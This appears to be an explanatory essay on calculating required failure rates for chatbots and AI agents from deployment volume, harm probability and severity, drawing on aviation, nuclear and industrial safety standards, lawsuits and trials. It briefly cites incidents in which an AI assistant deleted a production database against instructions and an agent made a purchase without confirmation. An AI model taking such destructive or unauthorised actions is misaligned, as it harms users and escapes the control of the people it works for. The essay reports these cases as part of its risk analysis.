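# Deriving required AI failure rates from deployment volume and harm severity

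## How a failure rate and a volume of use produce a number of incidents

A required failure rate is the highest rate at which a system can fail while the harm from its failures stays within a limit people accept. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry work with such rates because they cannot build a plant or an aircraft that never fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Chatbots and AI agents will also fail sometimes. Their required failure rate depends on the volume of use, the share of that use in which a failure could matter, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the amount of harm people will tolerate.

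### The terms

An *exposure* is one occasion on which the system could fail. For an airline's customer-service chatbot, each customer message is an exposure, such as a question about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a stated safety requirement, whether or not it hurts anyone. If the airline requires answers about fares to match its published rules, a wrong answer about the funeral discount is a failure. Air Canada's chatbot gave such an answer, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists the case among recent AI failures. An *incident* is a failure that leads to actual harm of a stated severity. In this example, an incident occurs if the customer trusts the answer, buys a full-price ticket and loses several hundred dollars.

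The other two terms are ratios. The *average failure rate*, p, is the number of failures divided by the number of exposures. A chatbot that gives 5 wrong answers in 10,000 messages has a p of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The *harm probability*, h, is the chance that a failure becomes an incident. If one in five customers who get a wrong answer acts on it and loses money, while the others check the website first or have no plans to fly, h is 0.2.

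The definition of an incident should include severity because equal numbers of failures can do very different amounts of harm. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on running large online services, compares two faults in a contacts app. In one, profile pictures sometimes fail to load. In the other, the app shows one user's private contacts to someone else, and Google advises taking the whole service down while engineers repair the fault. An operator therefore does the calculation separately for each level of severity.

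### The basic equation

Suppose the airline's chatbot handles a million messages a year. At 1 in 2,000 it gives 500 wrong answers, and a fifth of those, 100, cost a customer money. With N for the number of exposures per year, the general form is:

incidents per year = N × p × h

The airline can also start from the other end. If it decides that it will accept at most T incidents a year, the highest failure rate that keeps the expected number within T is:

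p = T / (N × h)

To limit losses to 10 a year instead of 100, the chatbot may fail in at most 10 / (1,000,000 × 0.2) of its messages, or 1 in 20,000. This is a tenth of the failure rate allowed for 100 losses.

Stating risk per year is a convention. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* recommends annual figures because they keep estimates bounded and consistent with one another. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. The essay also splits risk into probability and consequence, as most of industry does. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score for AI agents the same way, multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They leave that score out of their overall reliability average because an average could hide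 the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

The p in the equation is an average over messages whose chances of failure differ widely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled many answers to the same prompt and found that many prompts had a small but real chance, below 1%, of producing the behaviour they were looking for. Even prompts that the model refused on most attempts sometimes produced useful instructions for something dangerous. Much of the risk often came from the few prompts with the highest chances. Multiplying p by the number of messages still gives the expected number of failures, because that number is the sum of the individual chances however they are spread. But an operator who wants to know where the failures occur has to separate the risky share of traffic from the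 rest.

N × p × h is an expected number, so the actual count will vary from year to year. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. An airline that expects 100 losses a year would then see between about 90 and 110 in roughly two years out of three, though Pan and colleagues warn that field records of AI failures can vary more than this.

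A list of mishaps is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the equation also requires the volume of use. Rabanser and colleagues open with three mishaps: an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Without knowing how many times people used each system, nobody can tell whether it fails once in a thousand uses or once in a billion. Pan and colleagues complain that developers rarely record exposure, "so counts are not rates", and they decline to calculate rates from incident reports that lack it.

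### One failure in a million

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and handles 4 billion messages a day, or 1.46 trillion a year. These numbers approximate ChatGPT in late 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, attributes the user count to OpenAI's Adam Fry. The message count is a rounded extrapolation from mid-2025, when over 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

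If this chatbot failed once in a million messages, an excellent record for almost any product, its 4 billion messages a day would produce 4,000 failures a day, or 1.46 million a year. If one failure in 1,000 caused serious harm, such as an injury that puts somebody in hospital, there would be an average of 4 serious incidents a day, or 1,460 a year. Both rates are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements of any product. About one day in 55 would have no serious incidents and about one in 20 would have eight or more, even if the chatbot had not changed.

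Suppose the operator decides that it can accept at most 10 such incidents a year, a choice that needs its own justification. The required rate is then 10 / (1.46 trillion × 0.001), or one failure in 146 million messages. The operator could also reduce h without changing the failure rate. A change that made each failure a tenth as likely to injure someone, such as a warning that sends people to a pharmacist before they act, would allow ten times as many failures for the same number of injuries. Incidents also increase with use. Fry said that ChatGPT went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days. If each person kept sending the same number of messages, incidents would have risen by a fifth over those two months with no change in the model.

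### The same rate from one user's side

Four billion messages a day among 1.2 billion people is about 3.3 each, or roughly 1,200 a year. If one message in a million produces a failure, the average user would see a failure about once in 800 years and suffer a serious incident about once in 800,000 years. Someone who used the chatbot at this rate for sixty years would have about a 7% chance of seeing a failure.

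So nearly every user can truthfully say that the product has never failed them, even on a day when the operator logs 4,000 new failures. Users may also miss some of the failures they do encounter. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, which are noticeable in normal operation, like a flat tyre, from hidden ones, like a flat spare that nobody checks until they need it. A wrong dose in a fluent, plausible answer is often hidden, at least until the user takes it.

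Google argues that beyond some point extra reliability wastes money, because a person on a smartphone that works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. It measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, and suggests that a service with a lower error rate can treat its errors as part of that background. This is sensible when a failure means that a page does not load and the user taps again. It works poorly for dangerous advice, because each person who follows the advice and ends up in hospital adds one to the yearly total, however often their phone drops its connection.

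Small tests, like a single user, are unlikely to encounter a rare failure. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, a test of 1,000 typical messages has a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. In a trial release, 10,000 people using the chatbot for a month send about a million messages, so the expected number of failures is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. The developer could see no failures in the trial, launch to everyone, and have 4,000 failures on the first day with the same model and the same kind of user.

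### Nines

Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines, which is how many nines the success rate starts with when written as a percentage. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and one that fails once in a million times has six (99.9999%). Each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten.

In Google's example, a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of four nines can return 250 errors a day and still meet the target. At 4 billion messages, the same target would allow 400,000 errors. The table applies several reliability levels to the reference chatbot, again assuming that one failure in 1,000 causes serious harm.

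| Nines | Failure rate | Failures a day | Serious incidents | One user meets a failure about once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 40 million | 40,000 a day | 1 month |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 400 a day | 8 years |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 4,000 | 4 a day | 800 years |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 40 | 1 every 25 days | 80,000 years |
| 9 | 1 in 1 billion | 4 | 1 every 250 days | 800,000 years |

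A number of nines means little without its unit. Four nines (99.99%) of uptime allows a service to be down for 52.56 minutes a year, which is different from getting 99.99% of answers correct. For an agent that works through many steps, a high success rate per step can still produce a poor one per task. VentureBeat explains that if each of n steps succeeds with the same probability, the whole task succeeds with that probability raised to the power n. A ten-step task with three nines per step therefore fails about once in a hundred attempts.

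Estimates of how much work another nine takes vary widely. VentureBeat quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software, as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work." Google estimates that each increment can cost up to 100 times as much as the one before. On Karpathy's rule, taking the chatbot from six nines to eight would need a third as much work again as all the work up to six. On Google's estimate, it could be impractical. Better models may not bring the extra nines by themselves. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, for consistency, robustness and the ability to predict their own mistakes, and found only small gains on these measures while accuracy rose. Their tests do not reach anywhere near six nines, so they bear on the general trend but leave the rate of very rare failures open.

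### Whether AI needs more nines than other technologies

Some people think AI needs to be more reliable than any earlier technology has been, because so much could come to depend on it. People build on whatever works well enough, and AI systems already feed one another, as when a chatbot summarises a search result that another model wrote. If medicine, electricity supply and public administration all come to depend on such systems, faults that would be a nuisance in one product could do damage in many places before anyone had a substitute ready. The MIRI essay also compares AI with older industries, which by its account do not start an operation unless they can guarantee the level of safety that the possible consequences demand.

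A second argument compares AI with people. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a LessWrong post, roughly estimates how rarely humans fail badly. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, or one fatal decision in 10 billion at 100 decisions per mile. The estimate for commercial pilots is about one in a billion, and for McDonald's workers shouting racial abuse at a customer it is one in 2.5 billion customers served. The best text generators alyssavance knew of, at the research group Redwood Research, had reached 99.997% reliability, or one failure in about 33,000. This led alyssavance to worry about AI systems that appear safe, and almost always are, until they meet conditions nobody anticipated.

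Readers of the post objected that people are much less reliable than this. ArthurB pointed out that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because a later decision can correct most bad ones. Another reader recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes and have time to notice and correct it. Others gave some of the credit to road engineers, surgical procedure and institutions that catch mistakes. Search engines also return poor results constantly, yet people find them indispensable.

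In the basic equation, the figure for drivers corresponds to p × h, because it counts deaths per decision, while Redwood's one in 33,000 counts failures of the model and corresponds to p alone. Comparing the two directly therefore overstates the gap. The reference chatbot, with p at one in a million and h at one in 1,000, causes serious harm about once in a billion messages. That is the same order of magnitude as the estimate for pilots, although the chatbot fails a thousand times as often as it causes serious harm. Much of what looks like human reliability is a low h, the result of a century of work on roads, cockpits and operating theatres. The McDonald's estimate is harder to explain this way, because the abuse is itself the harm, but it rests on a guess that one outburst in ten reaches the news.

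The reply is strong where someone has the time and knowledge to catch a failure before it causes harm, but weak for an agent that acts on its own. When Replit's assistant deleted the production database, no customer had a chance to catch the mistake before it did damage, as one does when a chatbot misstates a fare. For failures like that, h is close to 1, so the required rate falls to about T / N.

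## Defining the failure and how often it leads to harm

The airline can check an answer about fares against its published rules, so two employees reading the same transcript would agree on whether the chatbot had failed. Most safety requirements leave more to judgement. Under a rule against "dangerous medical advice", one grader might count a reply that suggests skipping a pill as a failure, while another lets it pass because it also recommends calling a doctor. The operator then has two values of p, and two of the harm probability h, for the same chatbot and cannot tell whether it meets a required rate.

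### Writing a definition that two graders apply alike

A definition works best when a grader can apply it with only the transcript and a reference document. For medicines, an operator might write that a reply fails if it gives a dose, or a timetable for changing a dose, outside the drug's approved label and does not tell the user to ask the prescriber first. A grader who has the label does not need to guess what the user believed or did next, which matters only for estimating h. The operator also has to decide in advance whether ten bad replies in one conversation count as ten failures or one. They count as ten if each message is an exposure.

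Failure is often easier to define in laboratory science. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. To pass one task, a participant had to keep human cells growing through three rounds of transfer, with at least 70% of them alive after the first round and 85% after the others. A machine counted the cells, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI. Even so, after the trial had ended, the team lowered another task's pass mark to a fifth of its original value. They did this before learning who was in which group, so the change could not favour either group.

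No machine can count the harm in a paragraph of advice, so graders need rules for borderline cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sorted chatbot replies into five labels: safe and coherent, harmful, non-refusal, gibberish, and a mix of gibberish and harm. The hardest boundary was between safe replies and non-refusals. Broadwater labeled a reply to a request with harmful intent as safe only if it explicitly refused. A reply that changed the subject or suggested a harmless alternative without refusing was a non-refusal, and therefore a failure. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it counts as failures many replies that could not have helped anyone do harm.

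Broadwater used another AI model, GPT-4o mini, for the grading and checked 100 of its judgements by hand. Broadwater does not claim that the model grades as well as a human expert, and recommends a further audit of replies near the boundary between safe and non-refusal, because the failure rate depends heavily on that boundary.

An operator can measure agreement by giving two graders the same replies, but the raw percentage is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each grader flags 10 of 1,000 replies and they have only five in common. They agree on 990 replies, or 99%, yet two people who each flagged 1% at random would agree on about 98%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

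kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance-corrected agreement is about (0.99 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98), or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Grader errors matter more when failures are rarer. If the true rate is one in a million and a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, there will be about a thousand false alarms for every real failure.

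### How the definition moves the rate

Broadwater's method borrows from electronics, where engineers expose components to heat and vibration to reveal faults early. Like Jones and colleagues, Broadwater gave a model the same prompt many times. The study used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud, privacy violations and weapons. It tested four models and compared definitions of failure on two of them, Google's small Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each answered every prompt 100 times, giving 9,000 replies per model. In a conventional test with three answers per prompt, the two had looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1.

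| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS | Failures per 100,000 replies (Gemma / GPT-OSS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 5,361 / 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful replies and non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 19,504 / 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Harmful replies, non-refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 19,504 / 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma failed more often than GPT-OSS under all three definitions, by a factor of 2.5 to more than 11 depending on which one is used. That range would matter to a company deciding whether to pay more for the safer model. The gap varies because the models fail in different ways. About 14% of Gemma's replies were non-refusals, while about 6% of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. Failure rates also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. When Broadwater raised it from 0 to 0.8, GPT-OSS's failure rate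 under the broadest definition fell from about 8% to 3%.

Broadwater converts these rates into expected failures for a service with 100,000 queries a day. The conversion is valid only if every query resembles the test prompts, which come from a catalogue of risks. Most people ask a chatbot for recipes or help with an email, so the average failure rate over all traffic would be far lower.

A broader definition of failure raises p but should lower h, because the added failures are usually milder, so both numbers have to come from the same definition. Suppose that one harmful reply in 1,000 leads to an injury and that the added non-refusals never do. For Gemma, counting non-refusals raises p from 5.4% to 19.5% and lowers h from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,600, so the expected number of injuries stays the same. An operator who took p from the broad definition and h from the narrow one would overestimate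 injuries by a factor of 3.6, and the opposite mistake would underestimate them by the same factor.

### Severity classes

Five classes cover most harms from AI use: nuisance, financial loss, serious injury, death and mass harm.

- **Nuisance.** GPT-OSS returns gibberish and the user has to ask again.
- **Financial loss.** The Air Canada customer pays full fare after a wrong answer about the funeral discount. Futurism's *Quadruple It* reports eight lawsuits against OpenAI over heavy use of ChatGPT, in which the alleged harms include financial instability as well as mental breakdowns.
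- **Serious injury.** A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
- **Death.** Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after following what her parents say was ChatGPT's plan for coming off her medication. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes the case.
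- **Mass harm.** A chatbot helps someone make and release a dangerous virus. This example is hypothetical.

The boundaries between severity categories need to be numerical. A 2025 shooting at Florida State University killed two people, and the widow of one has sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. Whether the shooting counts as death or mass harm depends on the operator's threshold, which might be ten deaths.

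The same kind of failure can cause harm in several classes, so each class needs its own h. Suppose that, for the reference chatbot, one failure in 1,000 puts somebody in hospital and one in 50,000 kills somebody. The earlier limit of 10 serious injuries a year allows one failure in 146 million messages. A limit of one death a year would allow one in 29 million. The chatbot has to meet the stricter limit, which here is the one for injuries. Applying only the limit on deaths would have allowed five times as many failures.

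### From a bad answer to an injury

A bad answer causes an injury only if the person reads it, believes it and acts on it, and nothing prevents the injury. The probability of injury is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each calculated among the people who reached that step.

Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose for a painkiller. 80% of users read the dose, half of those believe it, and a quarter of the believers take it. One in 100 of the people who take it ends up in hospital. For the rest, the dose is too small to do damage or somebody notices in time. Then h is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, the figure used for the reference chatbot.

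Because the chances multiply, halving any one of them halves h. Fewer people will believe a wrong dose if the reply links to the official leaflet, and fewer will act on it if they need a prescription to get the drug. A pharmacist or relative who asks questions can stop some of those who would still act on it. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer that an expert would catch, so the same failure can have a higher h among the public than among doctors.

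Similar reasoning applies to deliberate misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, and the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, it estimates how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each tactic is to work, and how much damage a success causes. Splitting the sequence into steps also shows which step stops the most attacks and is therefore worth protecting.

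A reply can change how likely the later steps toward harm are. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors that she was reducing her medication. Her neurologist told the New York Times that he would not have considered a reduction, so telling him would probably have interrupted the plan. A reply that gives a bad timetable and discourages the user from mentioning it has a much higher h than one that gives only the timetable. An operator could reasonably treat replies that cut people off from help as a separate type of failure, with its own h and a lower permitted rate.

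### Estimating h from recorded incidents

The most direct way to estimate h is to divide the number of documented incidents by the estimated number of failures. Suppose the reference chatbot fails 1.46 million times a year and hospitals, courts and journalists document 15 serious incidents. Then h is 15 / 1.46 million, or about 1 in 100,000.

The true value is probably higher, because many harms go unreported. Someone who takes a wrong dose and recovers in hospital may never mention the chatbot, and the doctor may not ask. If the records capture one harm in 20, there were 300 incidents and h is about 1 in 5,000. If the operator accepts 10 serious incidents a year, an h of 1 in 100,000 allows one failure in 1.46 million messages, while an h of 1 in 5,000 allows one in 29 million. An operator who used the lower bound would therefore permit 20 times too many failures.

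If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, 15 recorded cases are compatible with a long-run average of about 8 to 25 a year, so chance alone would change h by less than a factor of two either way. The failure count can be much further off, because it is usually estimated by testing a sample of traffic. If the chatbot failed 146,000 times rather than the estimated 1.46 million, h would be ten times as high.

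The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a lower bound only if the chatbot caused all 15 recorded incidents and failures were not undercounted. Lawsuits show how hard it can be to establish the cause.

### What lawsuits can show

The Wan case is unusually detailed. According to City News Service, her parents allege that GPT-4o, the model she used, gave her a day-by-day schedule for tapering her anti-seizure drug from its full dose to nothing over about 25 days. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the parents' complaint, her blood contained about a fifth of the minimum effective level of the drug. If a court accepts the family's account, it could trace each step from the replies to the death. The case would then show that h is above zero for this kind of failure, and that the people who could have intervened did not know what was happening.

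It would not show how large h is. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, a figure that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* attributes to OpenAI. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the answers are wrong. Deaths divided by the number of people who ask estimates p × h, but separating p from h requires a count of wrong answers. The count is unclear even within this one case. The New York Times found that Wan expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times, and the number of failures depends on how many of the replies broke the requirement.

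Lawyers and companies also dispute the cause. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, say that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI answered that his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. If he had, h should count only the added chance of death from the replies, which is hard to determine for one person. By contrast, LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Mathias had no history of mental health problems, according to his family, and died 23 days after asking ChatGPT about ending his life. His parents say that OpenAI alerted nobody in that time.

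Many such disputes end without a court deciding whether the chatbot caused the harm. For example, Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, reached a "comprehensive settlement" with families who blamed it for injuries to minors, as Webb and Clayton (2026) report for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

The number of lawsuits also depends on lawyers. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI on one day, and the timing reflects when its lawyers finished their work more than when people came to harm. Families without chat logs, money or a lawyer are rarely counted. Some of the claims that are counted are weak. The Hindustan Times describes a man who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, although prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence.

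Incident databases can present allegations as facts. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers press reports about AI. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) classifies an event as an incident because of "realized harm" caused by the use of an AI system. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers seven lawsuits that no court had decided, yet its explanation describes the use of ChatGPT as "directly linked" to the suicides. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. Dividing the number of such entries by a failure count would count accusations as harms and miss unreported harms. The first error raises h and the second lowers it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

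Old cases can also be a poor guide to current products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, a day after Wan is thought to have died, and says that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. A new model may fail less often, which lowers p, or give replies that send people to a doctor sooner, which lowers h.

### Controlled trials

A trial can answer questions that lawsuits leave open, because it compares people who used AI with similar people who did not. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled building a virus from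 its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what novices could do once those safeguards had failed.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

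The AI group appeared to make more partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, and 68.8% of its members passed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but AI may have had no benefit at all.

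The trial covered only part of the route to harm. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The trial also used mid-2025 models, and participants did most of their work before GPT-5 arrived on day 28. The researchers note that specialised biology models have since reduced some of the errors that held people back, such as wrong DNA sequences, and they warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. An operator calculating a required rate in late 2026 could use 1.4 as a starting point, but should also check whether the system would still meet its target at 2.6 or higher.

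Trials are harder to run for everyday injuries, because no ethics board would let researchers give patients wrong doses to measure how many are hospitalized. Researchers can still safely measure the early steps toward harm. They could show volunteers a mix of right and wrong answers about imaginary medicines, then record how many notice the errors and how many say they would follow the advice.

### Expert judgement

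Where there are few recorded incidents and no trials, operators have to ask experts. Murray and colleagues rely on expert estimates because there is little data on harms that AI has actually caused. Experts first make their own estimates, then see and discuss each other's answers, and then revise them. For each step in the chain, an expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies these values together. The result is a spread of possible values for the total risk, which shows how uncertain the experts are.

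The same approach works for h. If experts put the chance that someone acts on a wrong dose anywhere between 5% and 50%, the operator can calculate the required failure rate at both ends. At 50%, h is ten times as high as at 5%, so the required failure rate is one-tenth as high.

Expert ranges can still miss the true value. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. They overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold and predicted a benefit from AI that the trial did not show. An operator who had built h from their forecast would have set a stricter limit than the trial's results supported, which errs on the safe side. No comparable trial exists for suicide or medical advice, so it is unknown whether expert estimates there are too high or too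 low.

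## Deciding how much harm is tolerable

An operator has to choose how many injuries or deaths a year to accept from its chatbot. It can measure how often the chatbot fails and estimate how many failures hurt someone, but it can't derive the acceptable number, T, from those figures. The permitted failure rate is proportional to T. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and factories have made such choices for decades, and several have published their reasoning.

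### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Rule 25.1309 covers the equipment and systems of large aircraft in the United States and Europe. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the European body that came before the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explained the numbers behind it in *System Design and Analysis*, its guidance for manufacturers. The JAA started from the accident record, in which aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. Faults in the aircraft's own systems, such as hydraulics or electronics, caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The JAA decided that new designs should do no worse.

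An engineer working on one hydraulic system cannot check that limit, because it covers every system on the aircraft at once. The JAA therefore assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 "failure conditions" that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely, such as the loss of all flight controls, and divided the limit equally among them:

1 per million hours × 1/10 = 1 per 10 million hours

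1 per 10 million hours ÷ 100 = 1 per billion hours

The JAA admitted that it chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, starts from the same accident rate and takes the same tenth of it in its account of EASA's version. A trade magazine article, Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, starts instead from roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, which regulators then cut to one to improve on the record. Both accounts reach the same limit, but in Sassofia's it kept safety at the existing level, while in Vertical's it required a fourfold improvement.

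Aviation regulators allow less severe failures to happen more often. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, uses terms that match EASA's and lowers the allowed failure rate a hundredfold with each step up in severity.

| Severity | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
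| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA does not certify an aircraft on calculated failure probabilities alone. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and it does not accept a calculation of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can occur. A chatbot operator could adopt the single-failure rule by requiring that a wrong answer can kill someone only if a separate check also fails, for example by having a pharmacist approve any change of dose.

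Dividing a limit among types of failure works less well for a chatbot than for an aircraft, because engineers can list most of the ways an aircraft can lose control, but nobody can list every way a conversation can hurt someone. Suppose an operator divides a limit of 10 injuries a year equally among 20 known types of failure, allowing half an injury a year for each. If a 21st type turns up, the total can exceed 10 even though every known type is within its share. Counting all injuries against one total avoids this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the FAA moved in this direction for rocket launches. The agency used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced these with a single limit of 100 for all three combined.

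### Safety levels for industrial equipment

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, helps engineers in factories and chemical plants turn a tolerable accident rate into a requirement for a single safety device. Suppose pressure in a tank rises to a dangerous level once every 10 years and would kill a worker each time if nothing stopped it, and the company accepts one such death every 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act.

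The standard sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels. A system at level 1 fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so the tank needs level 3. For equipment that works continuously, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 means between one failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. The required level depends on the accident rate the company accepts, and a reader can't tell how many deaths a "level 3" safeguard allows without also knowing how often the danger arises.

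### One person's risk

Many regulators start with individual risk, the yearly chance that one given person dies. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats 1 in 1,000 a year as about the most a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public who lives near a hazard. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in many industries use the 1 in a million figure, often because they copied it from one another.

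Between the two public limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death a year, or one death among them every 50 years on average. A second valve would halve the risk and so prevent 0.3 deaths over 30 years. If the regulator values a prevented death at £2 million, the valve is worth £600,000. The plant would probably still have to install it at £1 million, because the cost is not grossly higher than the benefit, but not at £50 million. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call the rule vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

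The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties its safety goals to the risks that people already face. A reactor should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of accidental death for people within a mile of the plant, and no more than a thousandth to the risk of dying from cancer for people across a much larger area. The NRC put the ordinary risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about one in 2 million a year.

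Regulators wrote these limits for sites with perhaps a few thousand neighbours. Among 10,000 people, a risk of 1 in a million a year causes about one death a century. Among the reference chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users, the same risk causes 1,200 deaths a year. The NRC's limit of 1 in 2 million would allow 600 deaths a year, and the HSE's upper limit for the public would allow 120,000. An operator that accepts one death a year across all its users is limiting individual risk to 1 in 1.2 billion a year, about 1,200 times stricter than the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million.

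Some users may also face a much higher risk than the average. Those 1,200 deaths might all occur among 1.2 million users who ask about seizure drugs or suicide. Each of them would face a 1 in 1,000 risk, ten times the HSE's limit for the public, even though the average risk over all users would still look broadly acceptable. An operator should therefore apply the individual limit to its most vulnerable users as well as to its average user.

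### Many deaths at once

Regulators usually set separate limits for accidents that kill many people. The HSE, for example, regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. To cover accidents of every size, engineers draw a frequency–severity curve, or F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same diagram, and a plant passes if its whole curve is below the line.

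Larger accidents have to be rarer, but regulators disagree about how much rarer. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires it to be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths | Dutch nuclear limit, per year | Limit in proportion to deaths, per year |
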